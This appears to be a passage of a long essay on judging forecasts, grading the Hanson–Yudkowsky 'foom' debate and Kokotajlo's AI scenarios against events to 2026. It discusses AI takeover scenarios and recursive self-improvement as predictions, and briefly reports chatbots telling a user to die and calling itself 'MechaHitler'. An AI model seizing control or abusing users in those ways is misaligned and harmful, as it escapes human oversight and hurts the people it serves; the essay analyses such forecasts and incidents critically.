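An unforeseeable event only partly excuses a missed forecast. A forecaster who gives a coalition a 90% chance of survival leaves 10% for everything that might destroy it, including an assassination that nobody could have foreseen in detail. The assassination explains why the forecast failed, but it doesn't make 90% a better estimate. If politics is as unpredictable as some of Tetlock's experts later claimed, they should have given probabilities closer to the base rate.

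Bad luck is a reasonable explanation for one missed forecast, and a grader can check it when there are many forecasts. If an expert gives ten independent events a 90% chance each, about one should fail to happen. The chance of four or more failures is only about 1.3%, so an expert with that many was probably overconfident.

"It was the right mistake" is a better defence of a decision than of a forecast. A government can sensibly prepare for a weapon that has a 30% chance of existing. But a forecaster who put the chance at 90% cannot defend that number by pointing out that preparing would have been wise even at 30%.

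The strength of the defence "it will happen later" depends on whether the forecaster gave a date. Forecasters who named a year have missed it and can at most ask for partial credit. If they gave no date, it may be too early to grade the claim, but anyone who counts early signs in its favour must also count their absence against it. The defence must also be open to both sides, so if people who expected a single unified AI agent may say that it is still on its way, people who expected AI services may say the same about those.

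Specific evidence helps support a claim that something almost happened. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a blog post that partly disagrees with Tetlock's scepticism about such claims, argues that if Lenin had died early in 1917, his followers would not have overthrown the Kerensky government, and that no other party seems to have seriously considered a similar coup. This claim concerns particular people over a few months, so a historian could look for documents that contradict it. The author is less sure about the following decades, when some other disaster might have ruined Russia anyway. A forecaster who says "it nearly happened" should likewise be able to name the event that prevented it and show that little else stood in the way. Some experts who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said that it would have done so without the leadership of F. W. de Klerk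 and Nelson Mandela. To support that, they would need evidence that economic and political pressure on the government would not have forced other leaders to do much the same.

Evidence that the outcome was nearly different should also count against forecasts that came true. Tetlock's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* describes critics on the left who argue that Kennedy was lucky to avoid a dramatic escalation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Suppose someone had given the crisis a 90% chance of ending peacefully. The ordinary squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If a grader agrees that war almost broke out and counts the peaceful ending as 0.7 instead of 1, the error rises to (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. A grader who would not make that change has no good reason to use the same method to improve a failed forecast's score.

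Tetlock asked historians and political analysts how the past might have gone differently, including in ways that conflicted with theories they held. According to one theory, when a state becomes too powerful, others unite to stop it, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. Experts who believed this doubted that Germany could have won the Battle of Britain by continuing to attack British airfields and radar stations. Most often, experts defended a theory by granting that such an event was possible but denying that it would have changed history much. They may be right about Hitler, but critics of a failed forecast can use the same argument, saying that the Soviet coup of 1991 might have succeeded for a few weeks and then collapsed.

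LeCompte notes that hedgehogs also did not accept the near-miss defence from their rivals, which makes their own use of it much less convincing. Tetlock and colleagues found that the debate over long-range forecasting itself allows similar double standards. Sceptics can dismiss any success as a lucky streak, and optimists can blame any failure on a badly designed study. Neither side had said how good or bad the results would have to be to change its mind. The researchers propose that rival schools negotiate these terms in advance, while neither knows which excuses it will need.

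## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate graded fifteen years later

Tetlock wrote his experts' questions himself and fixed the possible answers in advance. People who argue about the future of AI rarely do either, so a grader has to extract predictions from texts written for other purposes. A well-known example is the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011, and a technical report by Yudkowsky.

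Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI, meaning that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around in weeks or hours rather than years. It would get there by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version improves it further. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but he thought that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together and that no single project could do all the work.

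Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team deliberately built tools for building tools and showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community.

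Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. For example, leaked information and shared standards narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. They therefore agreed on much of what to look for but expected different results.

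### How 1a3orn graded it

Hanson and Yudkowsky both made incidental claims about what AI would be like before any foom, though neither wrote a list of forecasts. The blogger 1a3orn graded these claims in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). To avoid choosing quotations that suited one side, 1a3orn used only the book of the debate, which runs to about 700 pages, and gave page numbers for most quotations. The grading covers only claims on which strong evidence had arrived since the debate, and mostly ones that the debaters had repeated. 1a3orn admitted to skimming some parts and asked readers to report missed predictions with page references. The page numbers made it easy for one reader to check a concession by Hanson, which was one page later than 1a3orn had said.

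The debaters gave few probabilities, so 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised by later events, someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky. This is an informal likelihood ratio. It lets a grader compare two vague views without deciding whether either came exactly true, but it is open to hindsight bias.

### The claims that seemed easy to grade

Cyc is a database of facts about the world that people have been entering by hand since the 1980s, so that a program can reason from them. Hanson admired it and agreed with its creator, Douglas Lenat, that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood a little about numbers and logic but that "the rest of Cyc is bogus". He proposed replacing all its English words with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do.

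1a3orn judged Yudkowsky the clear winner on Cyc, because modern AI systems don't need it. The past fifteen years would have greatly surprised a believer in Cyc, though Hanson could reply that its makers still have customers and that the approach might yet recover. The verdict may understate Hanson's mistake. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the blogger Zack Davis noted that Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing first. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

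Yudkowsky also did better on whether AI would arrive before whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the scan on a computer. He expected AI first, while Hanson thought emulation slightly more likely to come first. AI has since advanced a great deal, while emulation has made little progress. But 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men were very uncertain about dates. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 80%, then even if AI had already arrived, the result would favour Yudkowsky by only about 1.8 to one (0.80 to 0.45).

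The next claim concerned whether AIs could share what they had learned. If they could, many projects would advance together, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky thought even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concepts, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many styles and then converge, which makes sharing easier.

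1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner. Most AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. They routinely reused parts of one network in another, and could even merge two image generators by averaging the numbers each had learned.

Several readers would have given this point to Yudkowsky. One said that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Another thought that two language models could, in practice, exchange knowledge only by training one on the other's output. Others cited experiments in which researchers had successfully averaged language models, but this generally requires models that share a starting point and their early training. The evidence is much better for Hanson's prediction that designs would converge than for his prediction that learned content would then move easily between them.

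Yudkowsky made a similar claim about sharing improvements rather than knowledge. He argued that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so its improvements "will definitely stay put, not spread". 1a3orn thought this was clearly wrong, because a better transformer would help with speech, images and text, whoever had invented it.

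But Yudkowsky's claim was conditional. He said that improvements would stay within the project that made them if AI projects still had completely incompatible designs, as they did in 2008. They no longer do, so the conditional claim is untested. A fair grade would still mark him wrong about the designs, because he plainly expected them to stay incompatible. One reader also suspected that 1a3orn had misunderstood him. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that modifies itself, while 1a3orn's evidence concerns improvements that people make.

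The last of the easier claims concerned the relative importance of algorithms and computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". 1a3orn judged Hanson right on this and considered it perhaps the most important trend of the period. In 2012 a network called AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, largely because graphics chips let its makers build it much bigger. From then until 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months.

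Some readers objected that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the transformer if someone had sent them modern chips, but might have made rapid progress on the hardware they had if sent modern research papers instead. Another reader pointed out that although training a model takes vast computing power, a laptop can then run a fairly good one. 1a3orn replied that such models were much worse than the best ones and could not keep learning as a human mind does.

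Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", who had not found better algorithms. He may be right that better ones exist, but his explanation resembles the defences that Tetlock's experts used. Someone who read him in 2008 to learn what AI companies would spend money on would still have been badly misled.

Hanson won three of these five claims, but 1a3orn says the two about sharing mirror each other. Counting them as one ties the score at two each. As with Kurzweil's paragraphs, how a grader divides the text can decide the result. 1a3orn gave the claim about computing power a little more weight than the one about Cyc, rather than simply counting claims.

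### The claims that were harder to grade

Hanson thought an AI would need the knowledge and habits that human civilisation had built up, which he called content. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the right design could do without much of it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without human content.

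Language models then provided evidence for Hanson's side. Developers train them on a large part of everything people have written, and they are far more general than a program that plays Go. 1a3orn thought this might give Hanson a fraction of a point, but that the original predictions were too unclear for either man to claim victory. Who was closer to right depends on whether systems like language models or systems like Go programs matter more for advanced AI, which nobody knew in 2023.

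The other hard case was establishing what Yudkowsky had predicted. In a later discussion, he recalled telling Hanson that humans have no "Car Design Cortex" and yet design cars, which suggests that a simple design can learn many unrelated skills. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, would support that view. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. This may be hindsight bias, but a word search cannot prove it. Yudkowsky may have worded the argument differently, and the book leaves out some of the original comments.

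1a3orn did find a related claim by Yudkowsky, that an AI could hardly match humans at biology research without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. In 2023, 1a3orn thought it was too early to grade this, because AI systems could not make long-range plans. By December 2026 the leading models carry out long projects, and the same models write software and prove theorems. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, although it doesn't show that a specialised system could never have done the same research.

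They also disagreed about how many discoveries separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. Yudkowsky suggested about ten important insights, or perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected a great many small ones. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, citing OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A reader replied that the transformer itself was a very simple idea and that GPT-4's main advantage was more computing power. If so, neither man was right about this step, because most of the improvement came from scale rather than insights of any size.

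### Who came off better

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, though a reader who weighted the claims differently could reach anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. Yudkowsky had already said in 2021 that he "came off better than Robin Hanson". He argued that DeepMind's success at Go surprised people who held Hanson's view, given how they had stated it in advance.

A reader of 1a3orn's post argued that Hanson would not have accepted the predictions he got credit for. The reader thought Hanson expected intelligence to require a lot of custom engineering for each skill, in which case deep learning should not have worked at all. The book supports both readings. Hanson wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources, but he also admired Cyc, whose makers were entering that content by hand. Compared with a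 follower of Yudkowsky, someone who believed Hanson in 2008 would have been less surprised by the cost of modern AI but more surprised that one general method could learn so many skills.

The result also depends on which disagreements the grader includes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Jotto999's post that Yudkowsky's view in 2008 seemed better overall than Hanson's. Unlike 1a3orn, he counted Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, said 5% in 20 years, which implies 400 years in total at a constant rate. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten randomly chosen analogy puzzles like the ones Mitchell used, and it solved nine. He still denied that Yudkowsky had clearly won, because the idea of a small group taking over the world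 with AI looked worse than it had in 2008.

In the same discussion, a year before 1a3orn's grading, Davis made the more general criticism that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. People can explain why an event fits their views almost as easily as they can defend the views themselves. One reviewer of 1a3orn's post compared this to astrology, and suggested that a prediction may never have been a real forecast if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed.

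1a3orn's verdict on computing power holds up fairly well against this criticism. If a few people with one desktop computer had built GPT-4, almost everyone would have called that a win for Yudkowsky, so it is fair to count the opposite result against him. The verdict on shared knowledge is less secure, because its critics and defenders looked at the same systems but disagreed about what Yudkowsky's view implied.

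Christiano tried to get a proper record by betting with Yudkowsky, but they agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had said beforehand that the result would be mostly noise, and a single two-to-one ratio is weak evidence about who understands AI better.

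### Failures chosen on purpose

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel listed dramatic predictions from several stages of Yudkowsky's career that had failed or looked overconfident. One was Yudkowsky's early belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel thought people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would cause human extinction because they believed Yudkowsky had an exceptional record, and he wanted to counter that impression.

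Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". Critics of his post objected to drawing conclusions from them, much as Kurzweil had objected to selective lists of his failures. One critic added that people who open up new subjects nearly always have mixed records, while people who never make bold claims have nothing to grade.

Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had read many old papers and posts, formed an impression, and used the cases that came to mind. He also conceded that his post had not shown how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's early insights about AI risk, but he maintained that the failures suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. That is a reasonable use of such a list, because someone who has repeatedly made one kind of mistake may be making it in their current forecasts too. But the list cannot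 show how often the person is right. 1a3orn avoids this problem by using a single book, though this leaves out what Yudkowsky predicted before 2008.

### How a verdict gets misquoted

Yudkowsky expected a small group to build the first real AI, and attempts to grade this prediction show how a grade can change over time. In 2022 Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "if anything even more improbable and crazy than it did then", pointing out that AI projects by then cost billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 in 2019. Ten months later, Davis counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

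Yudkowsky predicted that real AI would probably come from a small group, and Christiano said this "isn't yet settled". Elsewhere, in a sentence about Yudkowsky's views on how science works, Christiano mentioned both this prediction and Yudkowsky's prediction that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson. He called only the Higgs prediction incorrect.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) at first said that Christiano had presented Yudkowsky's view about small groups as a failed prediction. This treated "looking less likely" as "false". After a reader pointed out the mistake, Byrnes changed the wording to say that Christiano had used the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. Yudkowsky gave no date and nobody has yet built the kind of AI he meant, so the correct grade is "not yet due", with the evidence so far against him.

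Yudkowsky's critics have also had to correct their accounts of what he said. Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting record, but changed the word to "implied" after a reader objected that none of the quotations contained such a claim. Anyone who repeats a grade can avoid such errors by quoting the original prediction alongside the grader's exact words.

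### Computing power in 2026

Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks it is too early to say that Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. He does not expect language models to lead to superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, and guesses that developers could train one to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thinks that once this kind of AI did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. His main evidence is that the human brain works without a data centre.

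This argument protects Yudkowsky's claim about what is possible, but not what he led readers to expect. Hanson only had to show that progress would come mainly from more hardware and many contributions, and so far it has. He didn't have to show that an efficient AI is impossible. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind said that October that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the company's usual trend, and credited more computing power and organisational investment. This is one company's explanation of one model, but it is the sort we would expect if Hanson were right.

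Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines or programming libraries, and would not become autonomous researchers. That part of his case has weakened, because in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that he had cited as long unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argued that the steady improvement of language-model algorithms is weak evidence about brain-like AI, because it depends on those models using large amounts of data and computing power. If he is right, the debate about computing power could reopen, but only a working example would change the 2023 verdict.

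### Self-improvement in 2026

AI now helps to build better AI, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected. They disagreed about whether this would happen so quickly in one place that nobody else could keep up. Google DeepMind's October 2026 account suggests a slower process. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

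The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also credited it with improving the lab's position against its competitors.

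These accounts can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is a much weaker meaning of "recursive self-improvement" than Yudkowsky's. Such help can also matter a great deal without making progress faster. If each advance takes 30% more work than the last, and AI makes researchers 30% more productive, progress continues at the same speed instead of slowing. The October account is backed by figures, while the November one is the opinion of an executive with a reason to make his company sound impressive. AI's contribution may also have grown in the weeks between them.

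Steady progress is only weak evidence for Hanson over Yudkowsky, who has described his own view as business as usual "until the world starts to end sharply". Suppose Yudkowsky's view implied a 10% chance of a local burst by the end of 2026, and Hanson's implied 1%. The absence of a burst then favours Hanson by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one, whereas a burst would have favoured Yudkowsky by ten to one. Yudkowsky's central prediction is therefore not yet due, and people who call it refuted are claiming much more than the evidence supports.

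How companies use self-improving tools is more informative. UberTool would have kept its best tools to itself until it could take over whole industries. Christiano noted in 2022 that developers were already selling their AI coding tools, which fitted Hanson's story better. Google still sells its tools in 2026. It launched four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and the benefit Kavukcuoglu claimed was a better position among several strong competitors.

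## Scenarios graded against events: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom put dates on their claims, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, wrote an imagined history of AI for each year from 2022 to 2026. He published it as *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published a longer scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. Both scenarios give dates and sometimes numbers, so graders can check them in detail.

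### Why a story needs many grades

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history were true, and continued this way for each later year. This forced him to be specific, but it also made the story as a whole nearly certain to be false, since even 35 independent details that are each 90% likely will all come true only about 2.5% of the time. He expected the world to "diverge quickly" from his account, and he challenged anyone who might later criticize him for this to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out more accurate. Few critics can provide such a baseline, because few people write such stories.

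A grader therefore has to break the story into separate claims, which are not equally important. Kokotajlo mentioned in passing that campaigns would use AI persuasion before "Harris' election" in 2024. Donald Trump won that election, but it would be petty to count the wrong winner as a failed prediction about AI. Other details fail together because they depend on each other. In the story, AI propaganda grows powerful, this helps divide the internet into rival territories, and the chatbots in each territory take on its politics. Marking all three wrong would mostly count one mistake three times, as with the dependent statements in Kurzweil's book.

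The published story also lacks its ending. Kokotajlo later commented that in his unfinished draft, AI takes over the world in 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take decades had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. A good grade for the years up to 2026 covers only the less controversial part of his view, since the date of the takeover has not yet arrived.

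### Hits, misses and disputed items

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 on the correctness and difficulty scales that Arb had used for the science fiction writers. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. That is 54% right, or 67% if the ambiguous and partly right predictions get half credit. The share graded right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. The grades are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

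In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*. The table sorts the main items they discussed.

| Prediction, with its year in the story | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue can repay training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI was earning at a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Hit |
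| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Hit, with the date about two years out |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger (2025) | Companies trained models to reason and act at length | Hit |
| AI assistants finally work for serious tasks (2026) | They do | Hit |
| AI propaganda becomes widespread and powerful (2024–2026) | Kokotajlo found much less than he had feared | Miss |
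| The internet splits into ideological territories (2026) | It did not, though some partisan sites exist | Miss |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Miss |
| Agents come from training language models on games (2025–2026) | Agents came from training on mathematics, coding and web research | Right outcome, wrong mechanism |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He added that its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising, because people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. That is possible, but he cannot get credit for it, because if undetected propaganda counted as success, almost any outcome would fit his prediction.

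He graded the predicted split in the internet more strictly. Commenting on the 2025 grading, he joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Trump's founding of Truth Social might mean things were "basically on track". A year later he called the prediction a failure, since plenty of left-wing users had stayed on Twitter, now called X. He said a much more complete separation between X and its rival Bluesky would have counted as success.

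Chip supply shows how a check at a single date can mislead. In the story, the shortage eases in 2024 and a new one has begun by 2026. In reality, the first shortage never ended, partly because companies opened their new factories late. Someone who looked only at 2026 would find chips scarce and mark Kokotajlo right.

The two gradings contradict each other about model size. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring nothing "substantially bigger" than the models of 2023. The 2025 grader listed this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo had also predicted that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. The grader first compared this figure with a model trained on less than a tenth as much, and a reader then pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵.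 Because the prediction included a figure, the grader and the reader only had to settle which training run to compare it with, not what "substantially" meant.

Kokotajlo also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He now says the number is in the billions and cites this as proof that he was too cautious. Dixon made the same kind of error when he predicted thousands of amateur broadcasters and there turned out to be far more, and Luu failed him for it. Most graders would probably read Kokotajlo's figure as a minimum and pass him, but then they should pass Dixon too.

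The best-known and most generous verdict on the essay comes from Scott Alexander, who wrote of Kokotajlo in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right." His next paragraph begins "Okay, not literally all" and lists exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to praise the record of Kokotajlo, its lead author. His description of the essay as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" is easier to defend.

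### Agents by a different route

Kokotajlo expected AI agents to come from combining two kinds of AI. Language models had broad knowledge but did not pursue goals. The game-playing programs of the 2010s learned by reinforcement, meaning their developers rewarded them for success. In the story, developers train language models on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and in 2025 AI plays it as well as human experts. By 2026 they have used the same method to build assistants that do paid work.

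Agents that browse the web, use a computer and work for long periods did arrive in 2025. Developers did combine language models with reinforcement learning, but on mathematics problems, coding tasks and web research instead of games. The Diplomacy milestone came from a separate project, Cicero, in 2022. Kokotajlo thinks Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched human players only when they did not know they were facing an AI.

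How much credit he deserves depends on how specifically we describe the mechanism. He was right that language models would be combined with reinforcement learning, but wrong that they would be trained on games. Because he expected training on games, he also expected assistants that played video games with their users to be a major product. He told Collier he had not considered how expensive it is for a model to process a game's images, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring. It is best to mark the outcome correct and the role of games wrong, and to record the failed product prediction separately, as Dixon's case suggested.

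His prediction about how chatbots would describe themselves raises a similar problem. He thought companies would first make chatbots deny having feelings, and that competition for users would then push companies towards more interesting answers. Some companies have moved away from flat denials. Collier replied that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have shaped their chatbots' characters out of conviction. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

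### Whether "bureaucracies" meant agent frameworks

The essay's most unusual term is "bureaucracy", which means a system built from many calls to AI models. In Kokotajlo's example, a user tells an assistant to buy a USB stick, and a large bureaucracy receives the command and starts a smaller one that handles shopping. In the interview he described a bureaucracy as several agents, where one calls another and a third reviews the work, and said this was "basically the same concept as agent frameworks". Agent frameworks are software that developers put around a model so that it can use tools, keep notes and hand tasks to other copies.

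The comparison is mostly fair. *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, specifically describes models that write notes to themselves, larger systems that activate smaller ones, and developers who train the whole system to do tasks. A reader who took it seriously would have been well prepared for the agents of 2025.

The scenario matches events less well on the division of labour. In the shopping example, people build a separate component for each skill, while a single general model can now search, compare prices and place the order with much less structure around it. This difference matters for the dispute over AI services, because a set of specialised parts and a general model with tools are different predictions about form. Kokotajlo also wrote that in 2024 the models' notes to themselves would work much less well than people had hoped, but reasoning in text became one of the field's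 main methods that year.

The prediction also lacks a baseline. Collier asked Kokotajlo whether people were already working on such systems in 2021, and he could not remember. He also told her that "really large bureaucracies", with many agents working together, were one of the changes still to come in *AI 2027*. By his own account, then, the essay foresaw the simpler versions. A grade of mostly right seems reasonable, but the prediction's difficulty can't be graded until someone checks what other researchers were writing in 2021.

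### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds coding agents to speed up its own research. In the scenario, these agents automate coding in early 2027, and AI passes human level around the middle of that year. Most of the predictions are not due yet. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the first nine months in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

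Predictions with numbers were graded with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. If the scenario had a company reach some level of revenue in six months and it took nine, the multiplier would be 6/9, or about 0.67. Unlike a pass or fail grade, the multiplier shows how far the actual pace differed from the predicted one, so it suits a scenario whose direction may be right but whose speed is in doubt. It is less useful if events change direction, because then there is no pace to measure.

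Overall, they found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were far behind. The scenario predicted they would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

The 65% depends on how the graders averaged. When they grouped the predictions into categories and weighted each category equally, they got between 58% and 66%. When they averaged the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. For example, if the seven computing predictions had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight had 0.5, the mean of all fifteen would be 73%. If those eight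 fell into three categories, the mean of the four categories would be 63%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to weight by category because computing power is an input, and they were less sure of what AI would be able to do with it. That reason is sensible, and weighting by category gave them the less flattering result. But equal weights make a category with one prediction count as much as a category with seven. The choice of weights greatly affects the dates. The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, takes up all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months, around December 2027. At 84% it would start around May 2027, and at 58% around April 2028.

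A pace below 100% is also less of a failure than it sounds, because AI 2027 was faster than its authors expected on average. The summary that Manuel reposted from the scenario's website calls it their "best guess". But Astral Codex Ten described it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. When the scenario came out, mid-2027 was about 27 months away and mid-2028 about 39, so expecting the later date roughly meant expecting events to move at 27/39, or 69%, of the scenario's pace. By this estimate, the February result fits Kokotajlo's median well, though it counts against the scenario he published.

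One multiplier depends on which version of the prediction a grader uses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures coding tasks by how long they take people and estimates the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model in which coding is automated by March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as in AI 2027's original graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the right grade for the prediction readers saw, but the higher one is better evidence about whether the forecasting model works.

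### What the 17% meant

The lowest multiplier was for "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and argued that this was the most important part of the forecast because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the blog had misread the figure. Lifland explained that the figure described the pace of progress, but he wrote that progress was "17% slower", which would normally mean 83% of the predicted pace.

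The low figure came mainly from a change in the starting point. AI 2027 overestimated how useful AI already was to programmers. In a later randomised trial by METR, experienced developers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. Suppose uplift was first estimated at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted to reach 1.5 by December, but those figures were later revised to 1.1 and 1.3. The rise is the same, but measuring from the original 1.3 would show no progress.

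In an exchange with readers, the AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh. It is harsh as a measure of speed but fair as a grade of the forecast, because the forecast also misjudged the present, which made the predicted takeoff look closer than it was. Second Thoughts is also right that an average can hide the measure that matters most. The project's best counterargument was that AI companies' revenue, which is also closely tied to what AI can do in practice, had by then passed the scenario's projection.

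### The spirit of the prediction

Kokotajlo and Lifland found most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. One passage describes coding AIs that take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack or Teams and make substantial changes on their own. They saw no especially heavy use of Slack or Teams, but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more and more autonomously.

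Here the phrase is reasonable. Most readers in 2025 would have taken Slack as an illustration of the main prediction, which was about autonomy. If people had used Slack only to send AIs trivial requests, nobody would have called the prediction a success. But the spirit of a prediction is nearly always easier to fulfil than its wording, and in April 2025 it took little foresight to expect more autonomous coding agents. The passage deserves a pass at low difficulty, with the detail about Slack marked wrong.

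Graders who count a prediction as a hit because it was right in spirit should judge misses the same way. The scenario predicted that AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. A footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not provoke, and users had partly provoked Grok, so the wording leaves the case unclear, though it looks like a miss in spirit. The AI Futures Project listed it as a potential counterexample and left it unresolved, which was fair because the footnote was in the original scenario.

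The two graders admitted that several paragraphs about how companies train AI to follow a written specification were already true at publication. Those paragraphs should get no credit as predictions. The graders gave no count of the qualitative predictions, so readers cannot tell how much these easy ones contributed to the verdict that "most" were on pace.

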